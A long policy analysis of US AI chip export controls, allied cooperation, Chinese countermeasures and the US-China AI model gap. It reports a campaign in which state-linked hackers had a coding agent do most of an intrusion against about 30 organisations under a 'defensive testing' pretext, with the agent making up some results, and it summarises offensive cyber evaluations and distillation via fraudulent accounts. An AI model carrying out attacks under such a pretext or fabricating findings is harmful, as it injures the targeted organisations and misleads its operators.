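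China could end its dependence on imports without matching Nvidia. The investment firm Bernstein forecasts that Chinese production will grow from $16 billion in 2025 to $39 billion in 2027, or from 43% to 57% of the home market, and eventually exceed domestic demand, according to Aigazine's *China AI Chip Market*. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, in which Chinese memory factories expand much faster than most analysts expect, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That is 12–18% of what Nvidia may make in 2028, but 14 to 20 times Huawei's output in 2026.

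This depends first on CXMT mass-producing HBM3E, which could happen in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. If CXMT raised its yield from 20–30% to SK Hynix's 70%, the same wafers would provide 2.3 to 3.5 times as much memory. Huawei is also developing its own memory. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Huawei will present a design with twice as many data connections as the current standard in February 2027, though a conference paper is still far from mass production.

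But Epoch AI's forecast of 1% already assumes that CXMT will more than triple the number of wafers it uses for HBM from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028, and that its yield will improve. CXMT would have to do much better than that for Huawei to gain on Nvidia before 2030. After that, the outcome depends more on whether Huawei can stack large AI chips without ruining most of them. It is practising on phone chips, but their small dies have far fewer defects and produce much less heat.

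## Whether allied governments will keep up the controls

SMIC makes its best chips on Dutch and Japanese machines as well as American ones, so the limits on Chinese chipmaking will last only as long as several governments keep refusing sales. Suppose a Chinese memory factory tries to buy ten etching machines from Lam Research at $5 million each, and BIS refuses the licence. Tokyo Electron, Lam's main Japanese rival, makes similar machines. If Japan allows the sale, the factory gets its machines a few months late and China's chip output hardly changes. Tokyo Electron earns the $50 million that Lam would have earned and has more to spend on research.

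American companies can also move their own sales abroad. CSIS reported in 2024 that US toolmakers had greatly expanded their foreign factories to keep supplying China without breaking the letter of the law. Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, said that she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea". Allied cooperation matters most for chipmaking machines and less for AI chips, because American companies design the best AI chips and no ally sells a close substitute.

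### From CoCom to Wassenaar

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies dealt with this problem through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), set up in 1949. It eventually had 17 members, including Japan. They agreed on lists of goods to withhold from communist countries, and any member could veto another's request for an exception.

Companies in allied countries violated even CoCom's controls. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union large milling machines with Norwegian controllers, and American officials said Soviet shipyards used them to make quieter submarine propellers. In 1988 Congress barred the company's products from the American market for three years. So the United States punished allied companies even when it had a formal agreement with their governments and a common enemy.

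CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from 1996 and has 42 members, including Russia but not China or Taiwan. The members agree on a list of weapons and dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses), but each decides for itself whether to license a sale, and none can veto another's decision. Adding an item requires consensus, and Russia has used that rule to block new entries since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

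Governments have responded by agreeing on controls in smaller groups and then writing them into national law. In 2024 the United States, Britain, France, Canada, Japan and others adopted similar controls on quantum computers and some chip technology. BIS offered exemptions from its licence requirements to countries that did so. Working in smaller groups avoids the Russian veto, but no common list binds all the governments, and any of them can drop a control without asking the others.

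The understanding on chipmaking machines is even narrower. American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached it in January 2023, three months after the first US chip controls, and never published a text. So outsiders can judge what the three governments promised only from the rules each adopted afterwards.

The US has since become less able to conduct this kind of diplomacy. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from spring 2026, reports that BIS has restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings, cut back contact with foreign governments and lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier deals.

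### What the G7 has agreed

The G7 has no chip control regime of its own. At the 2023 Hiroshima summit, its leaders called export controls a fundamental way to keep sensitive technology out of military use and promised to cooperate on them. They also set up a platform for sharing information about economic coercion, such as a threat to cut off a country's supplies. In 2024 they created a contact group on semiconductors, and in 2025 they adopted a plan to reduce their dependence on a few suppliers of critical minerals.

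None of these commitments requires a member to block a sale, and a company cannot be fined for breaking them. The rules that bind companies are in national law and, for the three G7 members in the EU, partly in EU law. The EU keeps a common list of dual-use goods, but each member state decides on licences and enforces them. So the Netherlands, which is not in the G7, decides whether ASML may ship a machine to Shanghai.

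### What allied law restricts

| Economy | Its own controls | Where they are looser than the American ones | Business in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Licences for EUV machines, for the more advanced immersion DUV machines since September 2023, and for two older models since September 2024 | Officials can approve sales to advanced factories; no general ban on servicing | 27% of ASML's revenue in 2025 |
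| Japan | Licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023 | Officials can approve sales; no general ban on servicing | Roughly 40% of Tokyo Electron's sales in the year to March 2025 |
| South Korea | The Wassenaar list | No equivalent equipment controls as of December 2024 | Large memory factories owned by Samsung and SK Hynix |
| Taiwan | A list based on the EU's, and licences for sales to Huawei and SMIC since June 2025 | No equivalent equipment controls as of December 2024 | About a tenth of TSMC's revenue |

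The Dutch list of machines is close to the American one. In December 2024, officials told CSIS that BIS's limit for all of China started at ASML's NXT:2000i. The Dutch government already required licences for the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The larger difference is that BIS applies a presumption of denial to advanced Chinese factories, while Dutch officials review sales case by case.

Servicing is the other big gap. China has about 343 of ASML's immersion machines, according to *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Huxiu. They need spare parts, software updates and regular calibration, especially for multiple patterning. A ban on sales would limit how many machines SMIC can add, while a ban on servicing could reduce its output from the machines it already has.

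South Korea's position is different because its largest chip companies make memory in China and need to import equipment themselves. CSIS says Samsung and SK Hynix have received one-year waivers to import foreign DUV machines. American officials also worry about Korean toolmakers, some of which could replace American suppliers of deposition equipment. For now, the US foreign direct product rule restricts the Korean toolmakers' sales.

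### Why allies join and why they resist

The Dutch government said its 2023 controls were meant to keep Dutch machines from contributing to foreign weapons, avoid unwanted dependence on other countries, and preserve Dutch leadership in technology. Japan said it was preventing military use of its equipment and did not name China. Both governments also benefited from the American exemption for countries with equivalent controls, which let them keep the power to license their own companies' exports.

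Money is the most obvious reason for allied governments to resist the controls. ASML's total sales in 2025 were €32.7 billion, and China's 27% share came to about €8.8 billion. Zhang reports in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026) that the company expects China's share to fall to about 20% in 2026. Huxiu cites a Bank of America estimate that a full ban on DUV sales and servicing would cut the company's revenue by 14–15% and its operating profit by 16–17%.

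The loss might be smaller than that. ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026) cites the research firm Morningstar, which estimated that €5–7 billion of Chinese sales were at risk but thought ASML could redirect most of those sales to other customers. ASML may lose some of its Chinese sales anyway because of Chinese policy. In December 2025, according to CSIS, China told its chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. This rule threatens ASML less than it threatens Tokyo Electron, because Chinese companies supply only about 1% of the country's lithography needs.

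Allied governments also object to the US making the decision for them. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position days later. Germany has its own stake because two of its companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, supply ASML.

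The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that European controls had no leakage, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). If Dutch officials approve the sale of a machine to a Chinese factory, Šefčovič would not call it leakage because the sale is lawful, but members of Congress object to such sales.

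The Dutch also ask why they should give up sales of older chipmaking machines while Washington lets Nvidia sell powerful AI chips to China. The complaint is fair, since a machine approved today may take years to add to China's computing power, while Nvidia's H200 adds to it as soon as it is installed.

Distrust of Washington makes it harder to keep allied governments behind the controls. CSIS mentions American tariffs on European goods, threats against a NATO ally and fears that the United States might withhold weapons or intelligence. In June 2026 allies also lost access to American AI models. A government that worries about depending on the United States has less reason to let American officials decide what its most valuable company may sell.

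### Persuasion or compulsion

When the United States last relied on persuasion, Japan's controls took effect 289 days after the American rule of October 2022, and the Dutch controls after 329 days. Chinese factories could use that time to stock up. Compelling compliance through the foreign direct product rule can be faster, because BIS does not have to wait for a foreign parliament to act.

CSIS suggested in 2024 that South Korea might prefer to be subject to the American rule, because it could then tell Beijing that it had not chosen the restrictions. The Netherlands and Japan instead adopted controls of their own.

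Many in Congress think those controls leave too much out. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), known as the MATCH Act, would give allies a deadline. The version of April 2026 works in four steps:

1. Within 60 days, American agencies list the machines and the Chinese factories that the law covers.
2. They ask every allied country that makes such machines to stop selling them anywhere in China, and to refuse licences for sales to the listed factories and for servicing there.
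3. After 150 days, they either certify to Congress that all these countries have complied or name those that have not.
4. If any have not, the agencies extend American controls to machines and parts from those countries.

The agencies could delay the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps to comply. Even with that extension, allies would have 240 days, which is less time than Japan or the Netherlands needed in 2023, when both governments were willing. Under the April text, Dutch officials would have to match the list of products and also replace their case-by-case review with a policy of refusal.

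Under the fourth step, the agencies could claim jurisdiction over a whole foreign machine or restrict the use of American components inside it. For example, ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in San Diego for DUV machines, so BIS could forbid the use of those light sources in machines bound for China.

The advocacy group FDD Action's endorsement, *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026), argues that the act would close "the allied gap". The bill also mentions a "level global playing field", a commercial aim as well as a security one, because American toolmakers lose business when controls bar them from sales and repairs that Dutch or Japanese companies may still make.

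ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argues that a servicing ban would backfire because other technicians could take over the work, China would then build its own maintenance industry, and the West would lose its influence for good. ASML has an interest in opposing the ban, which would reduce its revenue, but Fouquet is probably right that the West could use this threat only once. The ban's value depends on how long Chinese technicians would need to learn the work. If they needed several years, the ban would serve the American aim of slowing China's chip industry, but a few months of poorer output would be a small gain for the lost influence.

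CSIS raises a different risk. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC depend on ASML's equipment, so cutting off service could reduce the world's supply of ordinary memory during a shortage and raise prices for American data centers too.

CSIS also says that the Dutch and Japanese governments cannot control items outside the Wassenaar list on their own, but this is doubtful. Both did so in 2023, and EU law lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. New rules would still take time and political support.

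### The MATCH Act in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act in April, but the bill then stalled for months and moved again after the scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act's chances of passing improved greatly.

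Five days later the House and Senate released drafts with identical language on export controls. Stan (2026) reports in *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* that the drafts keep the 150-day deadline and the five-year limit on the law, and would require a licence for servicing at Chinese chip factories. They exempt factories in China with non-Chinese owners, which protects Samsung and SK Hynix and removes one of South Korea's main reasons to object. The act was not yet law on 9 December, though Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week. If the president signed it at the end of December, allies would have until about 30 May 2027 to comply, or late August with an extension.

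The defence bill also includes the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would now ban Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months. The ban would partly address the Dutch complaint about American inconsistency, although the US government could still license sales of the older H200.

The Dutch government was still trying to stop the MATCH Act on 9 December, when Sjoerdsma travelled to Washington. Prime Minister Rob Jetten had called the act "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), published in China's state-run *Global Times*, reports, citing Reuters, that if the act passes, the Dutch plan to consider countermeasures with the EU and ask Washington not to enforce it. Since 2023, the EU has had a law against economic coercion that allows it to restrict trade in response.

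A dispute of that kind could weaken the controls even if ASML obeyed the American rule. BIS has few staff abroad and relies on Dutch officials to check exports and share what they know about buyers. Even if BIS could force ASML to stop a sale, it could not make the Dutch government look for new shell companies. Forcing companies to comply therefore works better for a small number of large, traceable machines than for spare parts, which are easy to resell.

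### China's counter-measures

China's strongest reply is its control of raw materials. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) says that China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets and other parts. China has restricted several materials since the chip controls began:

| Measure | Whom it affects | Status in early December 2026 |
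|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium (August 2023) | Buyers in every country | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony (December 2024) | The United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | Buyers in every country | In force |
| Licences for five more rare earths, and for some foreign goods that contain Chinese material (October 2025) | Buyers in every country | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

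China's October 2025 measure resembles the foreign direct product rule because it claimed control over goods made abroad with Chinese materials. Most of these measures also apply to American allies. After April 2025, European car-parts makers closed some production lines for lack of magnets, and Suzuki reportedly paused production of a small car in Japan.

The dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips for cars, shows how far the damage can spread. The Dutch government took control of the company in autumn 2025, partly because of American pressure over the Affiliates Rule, according to CSIS. China retaliated by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, and the Japanese carmaker Honda had to shut down production in Mexico. The Dutch government suspended its order that November.

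Chinese retaliation has changed American policy more clearly than it has changed allied export controls. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule in 2025 in return for minerals, and Lutnick linked the renewed H20 sales to magnets. The Netherlands extended its controls to older DUV machines in 2024 and to some measuring equipment in 2025, after China began restricting gallium and germanium. Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government has repealed its 2023 controls.

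But fear of retaliation can also stop a government from adopting a control at all, and a count of repeals would miss these cases. South Korea's reluctance may be an example. An EU member is exposed too, because it issues its own licences and China can punish it separately. Chen (2026) reports in *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* that French President Emmanuel Macron, at a meeting with Jetten in Paris in early December, said Europe "must show solidarity" with a member state under economic pressure. Macron did not name a country, but the Dutch may soon need that support against pressure from both Washington and Beijing.

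China renewed its suspension of the October 2025 measures for only two months while it negotiated a broader trade deal with the United States, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). If Congress passes the MATCH Act in December, Beijing will have to decide within weeks whether to renew the suspension again. It could also spare the United States and restrict supplies to the Netherlands or Japan, which would raise the economic cost to those governments of meeting the American deadline.

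## Whether less computing power holds back China's AI and its military use

A chip shortage could lead Chinese developers to train weaker models, or leave them without enough chips to run good models for many users at once. China's armed forces might also lose some capability, though an army often wants different things from AI than a software company does. Each effect needs its own evidence. A Chinese model that matches an American one in tests may still take too much computing power to use in every factory. For military use, a model years behind the best may be good enough to identify ships in a satellite image.

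### The gap between the best models

In February 2025 DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American model. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) puts the lead of Anthropic's top model at 2.7% in March 2026 and quotes the finding in Stanford University's AI Index that the gap had "effectively closed". Both results are out of date, because developers in both countries have since released much stronger models.

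The Beijing developer Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), the model took 93 days to reach the level of a proprietary American model on the Progress Index, which tracks gains across model releases. It scored 46 to 47 on the Intelligence Index of the firm Artificial Analysis, 11 or 12 points below the leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The 93 days probably understate the gap, since better American models already existed.

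Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Evaluators disagree about whether the gap is growing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro, from April 2026, performed about as well as an OpenAI model eight months older, and concluded that China was falling further behind. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip controls, so this conclusion suits its own department. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap.

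Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the opposite trend, but only for cybersecurity. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, perform like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to 10 months through most of 2025.

A reasonable estimate of the US lead over China in AI for late 2026 is three to eight months, well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants.

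### Kimi K3 and hacking

A model can match its rivals on overall scores and still be far behind in an ability that matters to armed forces. Chris McGuire writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) that Moonshot said Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was comparable to the best available American models. The British and American institutes then jointly tested its hacking ability.

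*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) covers two tests. In ExploitBench, a model receives a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs in web pages, and tries to turn it into a working attack. The benchmark measures how far the model gets with each of 41 flaws. The last stage, arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker take over the target. The other test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the American average on ExploitBench.

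| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws taken as far as code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the network | 1 in 10 | None reported | 6 or 7 in 10 for the best |

Ten attempts is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A model that normally succeeded half the time would have about a 1% chance of succeeding at most once in ten attempts. The institutes call the results preliminary, and the simulated network had no defenders to notice an intruder. The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. Ordinary customers would find a smaller difference, because the public versions of the American models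 have safeguards against such work, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

A model can score far below its rivals while being only a few months behind them. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A Chinese model from July that was four to seven months behind would match American models from mid-December to mid-March, before those jumps. Because each month of delay leaves a larger gap in ability when AI improves faster, a lead of a few months may matter more now than it did in 2024.

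### Why the gap isn't wider

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the cost of building a leading model multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. If spending alone determined ability, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would be 1.8 to 3.3 years behind.

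This calculation is crude because it compares whole companies rather than single training runs, and Alibaba has far more money than Z.AI. Methods also improve, so a developer today can build a better model than the leader once could with the same compute. Still, Chinese developers are months behind rather than years, so something is making up for much of the missing compute.

Efficient design partly explains how Chinese developers build good models with less computing power. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), so each token takes about one twenty-seventh of the arithmetic that using every parameter would require. Z.AI says that a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times as large. Chinese developers also publish most of their models, so they can build on one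 another's work. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) considers this openness one reason they stay close to the frontier despite their limited compute. But American developers can adopt the same methods, as Amodei argued, so efficiency does more to explain the quality of Chinese models than the small gap between them and American ones.

Chinese developers also benefit from chips in other countries. The Information reported that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). If that is right, K3 is weak evidence that Chinese developers can do without American hardware, and better evidence that the rules before November 2026 let them use it.

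The most disputed explanation is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The most useful outputs show how a model reasons through a problem step by step. Reasoning is among the most expensive abilities to develop. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes how a developer can collect these steps and train a smaller model to imitate them, without repeating the original training.

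Anthropic says Chinese developers have distilled its models on a very large scale. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes over 13 million exchanges with its models to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* puts Moonshot's total at more than 3.4 million exchanges. In the largest alleged campaign, which came later, operators linked to Alibaba made 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might make, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to detect.

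*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, but defended distillation as a common practice that American companies use themselves (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry would have little need to defend the practice if Chinese companies had not used it, but its defence does not show how much they took or whether they broke any law.

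How much distillation helps is disputed. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House said that distilled models "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" but lack the full ability of the originals. K3 fits that description, since it was much weaker at hacking than Moonshot's general claims suggested. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason. Distillation could have this effect because American companies' public models refuse many requests for attacks, so a developer that copies their answers would collect few good examples. But K3 may instead have been a few months behind. Lebovic (2026) disputes the White House's view in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's earlier GLM-5.1 as a counterexample.

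Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that outputs from a frontier model give a new model a good start in reasoning, but denies that they are the main cause of Chinese progress or that losing them would slow it much. This claim began to be tested in autumn 2026, when American developers tightened their safeguards against distillation and Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter, cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), partly blamed the safeguards for the delay and said that new limits on renting chips could push the release into 2027. Moonshot, which usually leaves six months between major models, reportedly expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its computing power abroad.

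These reports suggest that both distillation and foreign chips matter, and that Beren was too confident. But they rely on anonymous sources, and people at Chinese companies may have reasons to exaggerate, such as persuading Beijing to approve more Nvidia chip imports. A late release also does not necessarily widen the gap. Z.AI released GLM-5.4 in the month it had planned to release GLM-5.5, so its customers still got an improved model.

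### Running a model for many users

Running a popular model can soon take more computing than training it did. As a rule of thumb, training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as writing an answer, because the developer must also calculate how to adjust the model. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model on 30 trillion tokens, and 100 million people then each receive 10,000 tokens of answers a day. After 90 days, the model will have written 90 trillion tokens, and running it will have taken about as much arithmetic as training it.

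Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks autonomously, use computing power much faster. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second nonstop produces 4.3 million a day, the same amount that 432 of those users receive in total. A million such agents would write the 90 trillion tokens in three weeks. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a country could have enough chips to train an excellent model but too few to run it at scale. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that serving users already takes over three times as much of China's compute as training does.

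A shortage of computing power can lower the quality of a model's answers as well as their number. Many models do better on hard problems if they can reason for longer, which takes more computing power. TheWhiteBox's *US China War Guide for 2026 Part Two* argues that Chinese companies use much less computing power on each task, so the gap between the two countries' models widens when ordinary customers use them. The argument is plausible, but it needs to be tested on the versions of Chinese and American models that customers receive.

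The low prices of Chinese models do not rule out a shortage of computing power, because a company with few chips can still sell cheaply to the limited number of users it can serve. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro both solved every time, Opus cost about 45 times as much. DeepSeek may need far less computing power for each answer, or it may accept a smaller profit.

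Publishing the weights also lets Chinese developers reach users without supplying the chips. A company in Brazil that downloads a Chinese model can run it in its own data center. Luong counts more than 100,000 models that other developers have derived from Alibaba's Qwen. So the chip shortage may do little to stop Chinese AI from spreading abroad, and more to limit its use inside China.

A shortage of computing power could hurt Beijing's plan to spread AI through the economy, which matters more to Chinese policymakers than building artificial general intelligence, as the analyst Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026. Companies also need chips for both research and serving users, so a company with too few may improve its next model more slowly.

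### What the armed forces can get

There is good evidence that Chinese military bodies want American chips. The purchases of restricted Nvidia chips that C4ADS found are the most direct recent example, although not all of the buyers had ties to the defence industry. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report that China's top nuclear-weapons laboratory was using American chips decades after the United States banned sales to it. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, cites a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, of over 9,000 requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army issued to companies in 2023 and 2024. Such requests can show what the army wants, but not whether it received the equipment or whether the equipment made its units more effective.

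A military laboratory can download a model instead of training its own. At 8 bits per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights take up 2.8 terabytes. Five servers with eight H100s each have 3.2 terabytes of memory, enough for the weights and some working data. A laboratory with 300 H100s could therefore run seven copies of one of the best open-weight models in the world, each handling many requests at once. But it would struggle to supply agents to every headquarters and intelligence unit in the country.

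The performance of the army's AI may thus depend less on the chips it buys than on the quality of the models it can download. This strengthens the case for restricting civilian developers, since a rule that delays Moonshot's next model also delays the army's use of it. But the army would not have to wait for Moonshot if a foreign company released a better open-weight model first.

State hackers can also rent an American model. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign, detected in September 2025, in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's own coding agent against about 30 organisations. The hackers disguised the attack as defensive testing. The agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, but people had to check its results because it made some of them up. The group broke into only a few targets. Export controls on chips would not have stopped this,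 because Anthropic supplied the computing power, but better checks on customers might have.

Repeated attempts can make up for some of a weaker model's faults. K3 completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts. If that is its true success rate and the attempts are independent, it would succeed at least once in 20 attempts about 88% of the time. At GLM-5.2's price per run, the 20 attempts would cost $920. In a real network, however, early failures might alert the defenders. Repetition would also do little for tasks the model cannot yet do, and K3 did not achieve code execution with any of the 41 browser flaws. A shortage of chips would therefore reduce the number of weakly protected networks an army could attack at once, and a worse model would keep it out of some well-protected ones.

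### What "Whack-a-Chip" tested

Critics of the controls often argue that many military uses need only modest hardware, which no realistic rule could keep from a large country. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta and colleagues call hardware controls futile. They studied the public code and documents of Tencent, which had said it trained its November 2024 model, Hunyuan-Large, on H20s. They ran no experiments on military uses, so the paper does not test the critics' argument.

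The researchers also tried to work out Tencent's hardware from its code. The training code uses a communications library that works only with Nvidia chips, so it could not have run on AMD's. It uses a compact number format that Nvidia has supported only since the A100 generation. It also lets chips read one another's memory directly over a fast network, which Nvidia allows only on its data center products. This left a few modern data center chips, but the researchers could not tell from the code whether Tencent had used A100s, H100s or H20s.

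The claim about H20s therefore depends on Tencent's word. Tencent had a reason to name the H20, which was legal to buy, rather than a banned chip. If its account is true, a Chinese company could train a large and useful model on hardware the United States then allowed. The restriction may still have hindered Tencent. Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but its arithmetic speed is only about 15% of the H100's. They also compared Hunyuan-Large with other open models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, rather than with the best closed American ones.

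Their closest example of a military use is software that finds illegal fishing boats and could find warships just as well. The example shows how hard it is to separate civilian AI from military AI, but they do not measure the hardware the software needs. They propose a test that could settle the question. The US government would choose the uses of AI that most threaten public safety, set benchmarks for them, and train models on restricted hardware to see how well the models performed.

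The effect of having less computing power probably varies by use. Software that recognises ships can be small enough to run on a single chip, so chip controls are unlikely to keep it from any army. Turning flaws in a modern browser into working attacks seems to take much more computing power, since even K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, could not take over the browser. The claim about modest hardware probably holds for many of the tasks armies already use AI for, but not for some of the newest and most dangerous ones.

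### Judging the controls without a comparison

Moonshot expects its next model to take twice as long to develop if it loses its chips abroad. This is the most useful finding on slowing China's frontier AI, and it is the kind of partial delay that supporters of the controls hope for. It also raises doubts about the earlier rules, because Moonshot built K3 while they were in force.

The hacking tests suggest that the controls help keep an American lead in a field that matters to both countries' security. But Kimi K3.1 Pro reached an American model's level in 93 days, which is evidence that the lead is not secure. The controls do worst at denying AI to China's military, which can buy a few chips, download a good model or use an American one under a false identity. They might still deny it the best hacking ability and enough computing power to use AI everywhere.

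Even the favourable findings do not show that the controls caused the gap. That would require knowing how China would have developed without them. A before-and-after comparison is difficult because Epoch AI's record of the gap begins in 2023, after the first rule. Chinese developers also legally bought H800s and then H20s for much of the time since, so it is hard to say when the controls began to limit them.

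Amazon, a rich American company that the controls do not affect, has also lagged. Its Ergo model took 177 days to reach the level of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the Progress Index, nearly twice as long as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro took to match the American model it was compared with. Some of Moonshot's lag might therefore exist without any controls. But the two companies were catching up with different models, and Amazon may not have been trying to build the strongest model it could.

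The November 2026 rule may allow a better comparison, because some Chinese developers rent many more chips abroad than others. If the heaviest renters fall behind the rest in 2027, the rule will probably be part of the reason. However, American companies were tightening their safeguards against distillation at about the same time. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare developers that lost their foreign chips but had never relied much on American models' outputs with developers that had relied heavily on those outputs but kept their chips. Such developers may be hard to find, because China has only a handful of frontier developers and US officials have accused six of them of distillation.

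## Who is shut out and who has a say

The controls target China, but American rules also set terms for most other countries that want AI chips. Critics complain that these rules keep poorer countries short of computing power and that those countries have no part in writing them. The evidence is much stronger for the second complaint.

### Three groups of countries

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted almost every country into one of three groups. The terms in the table come from the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the group memberships come from CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*.

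| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips, 2025–2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured allies | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan | No limit |
| Middle group | Most other countries, including Brazil, India, Israel, Malaysia, Poland and Switzerland | About 50,000 H100e per country, or 100,000 if the government aligned its policies with Washington's |
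| Arms-embargoed states | China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and others | Presumption of denial |

The quota was 49,901 H100e for all three years, which CSIS valued at about $1.25 billion. A buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100e without a licence, and these orders did not count towards the quota. The White House said the "overwhelming majority" of orders were smaller than this, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations. A company in the middle group could also apply for its own allowance, which would have risen to 320,000 H100e by the end of 2027. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that these allowances were separate from the country's quota. To get one, a company had to meet strict security standards and cut its supply ties with China.

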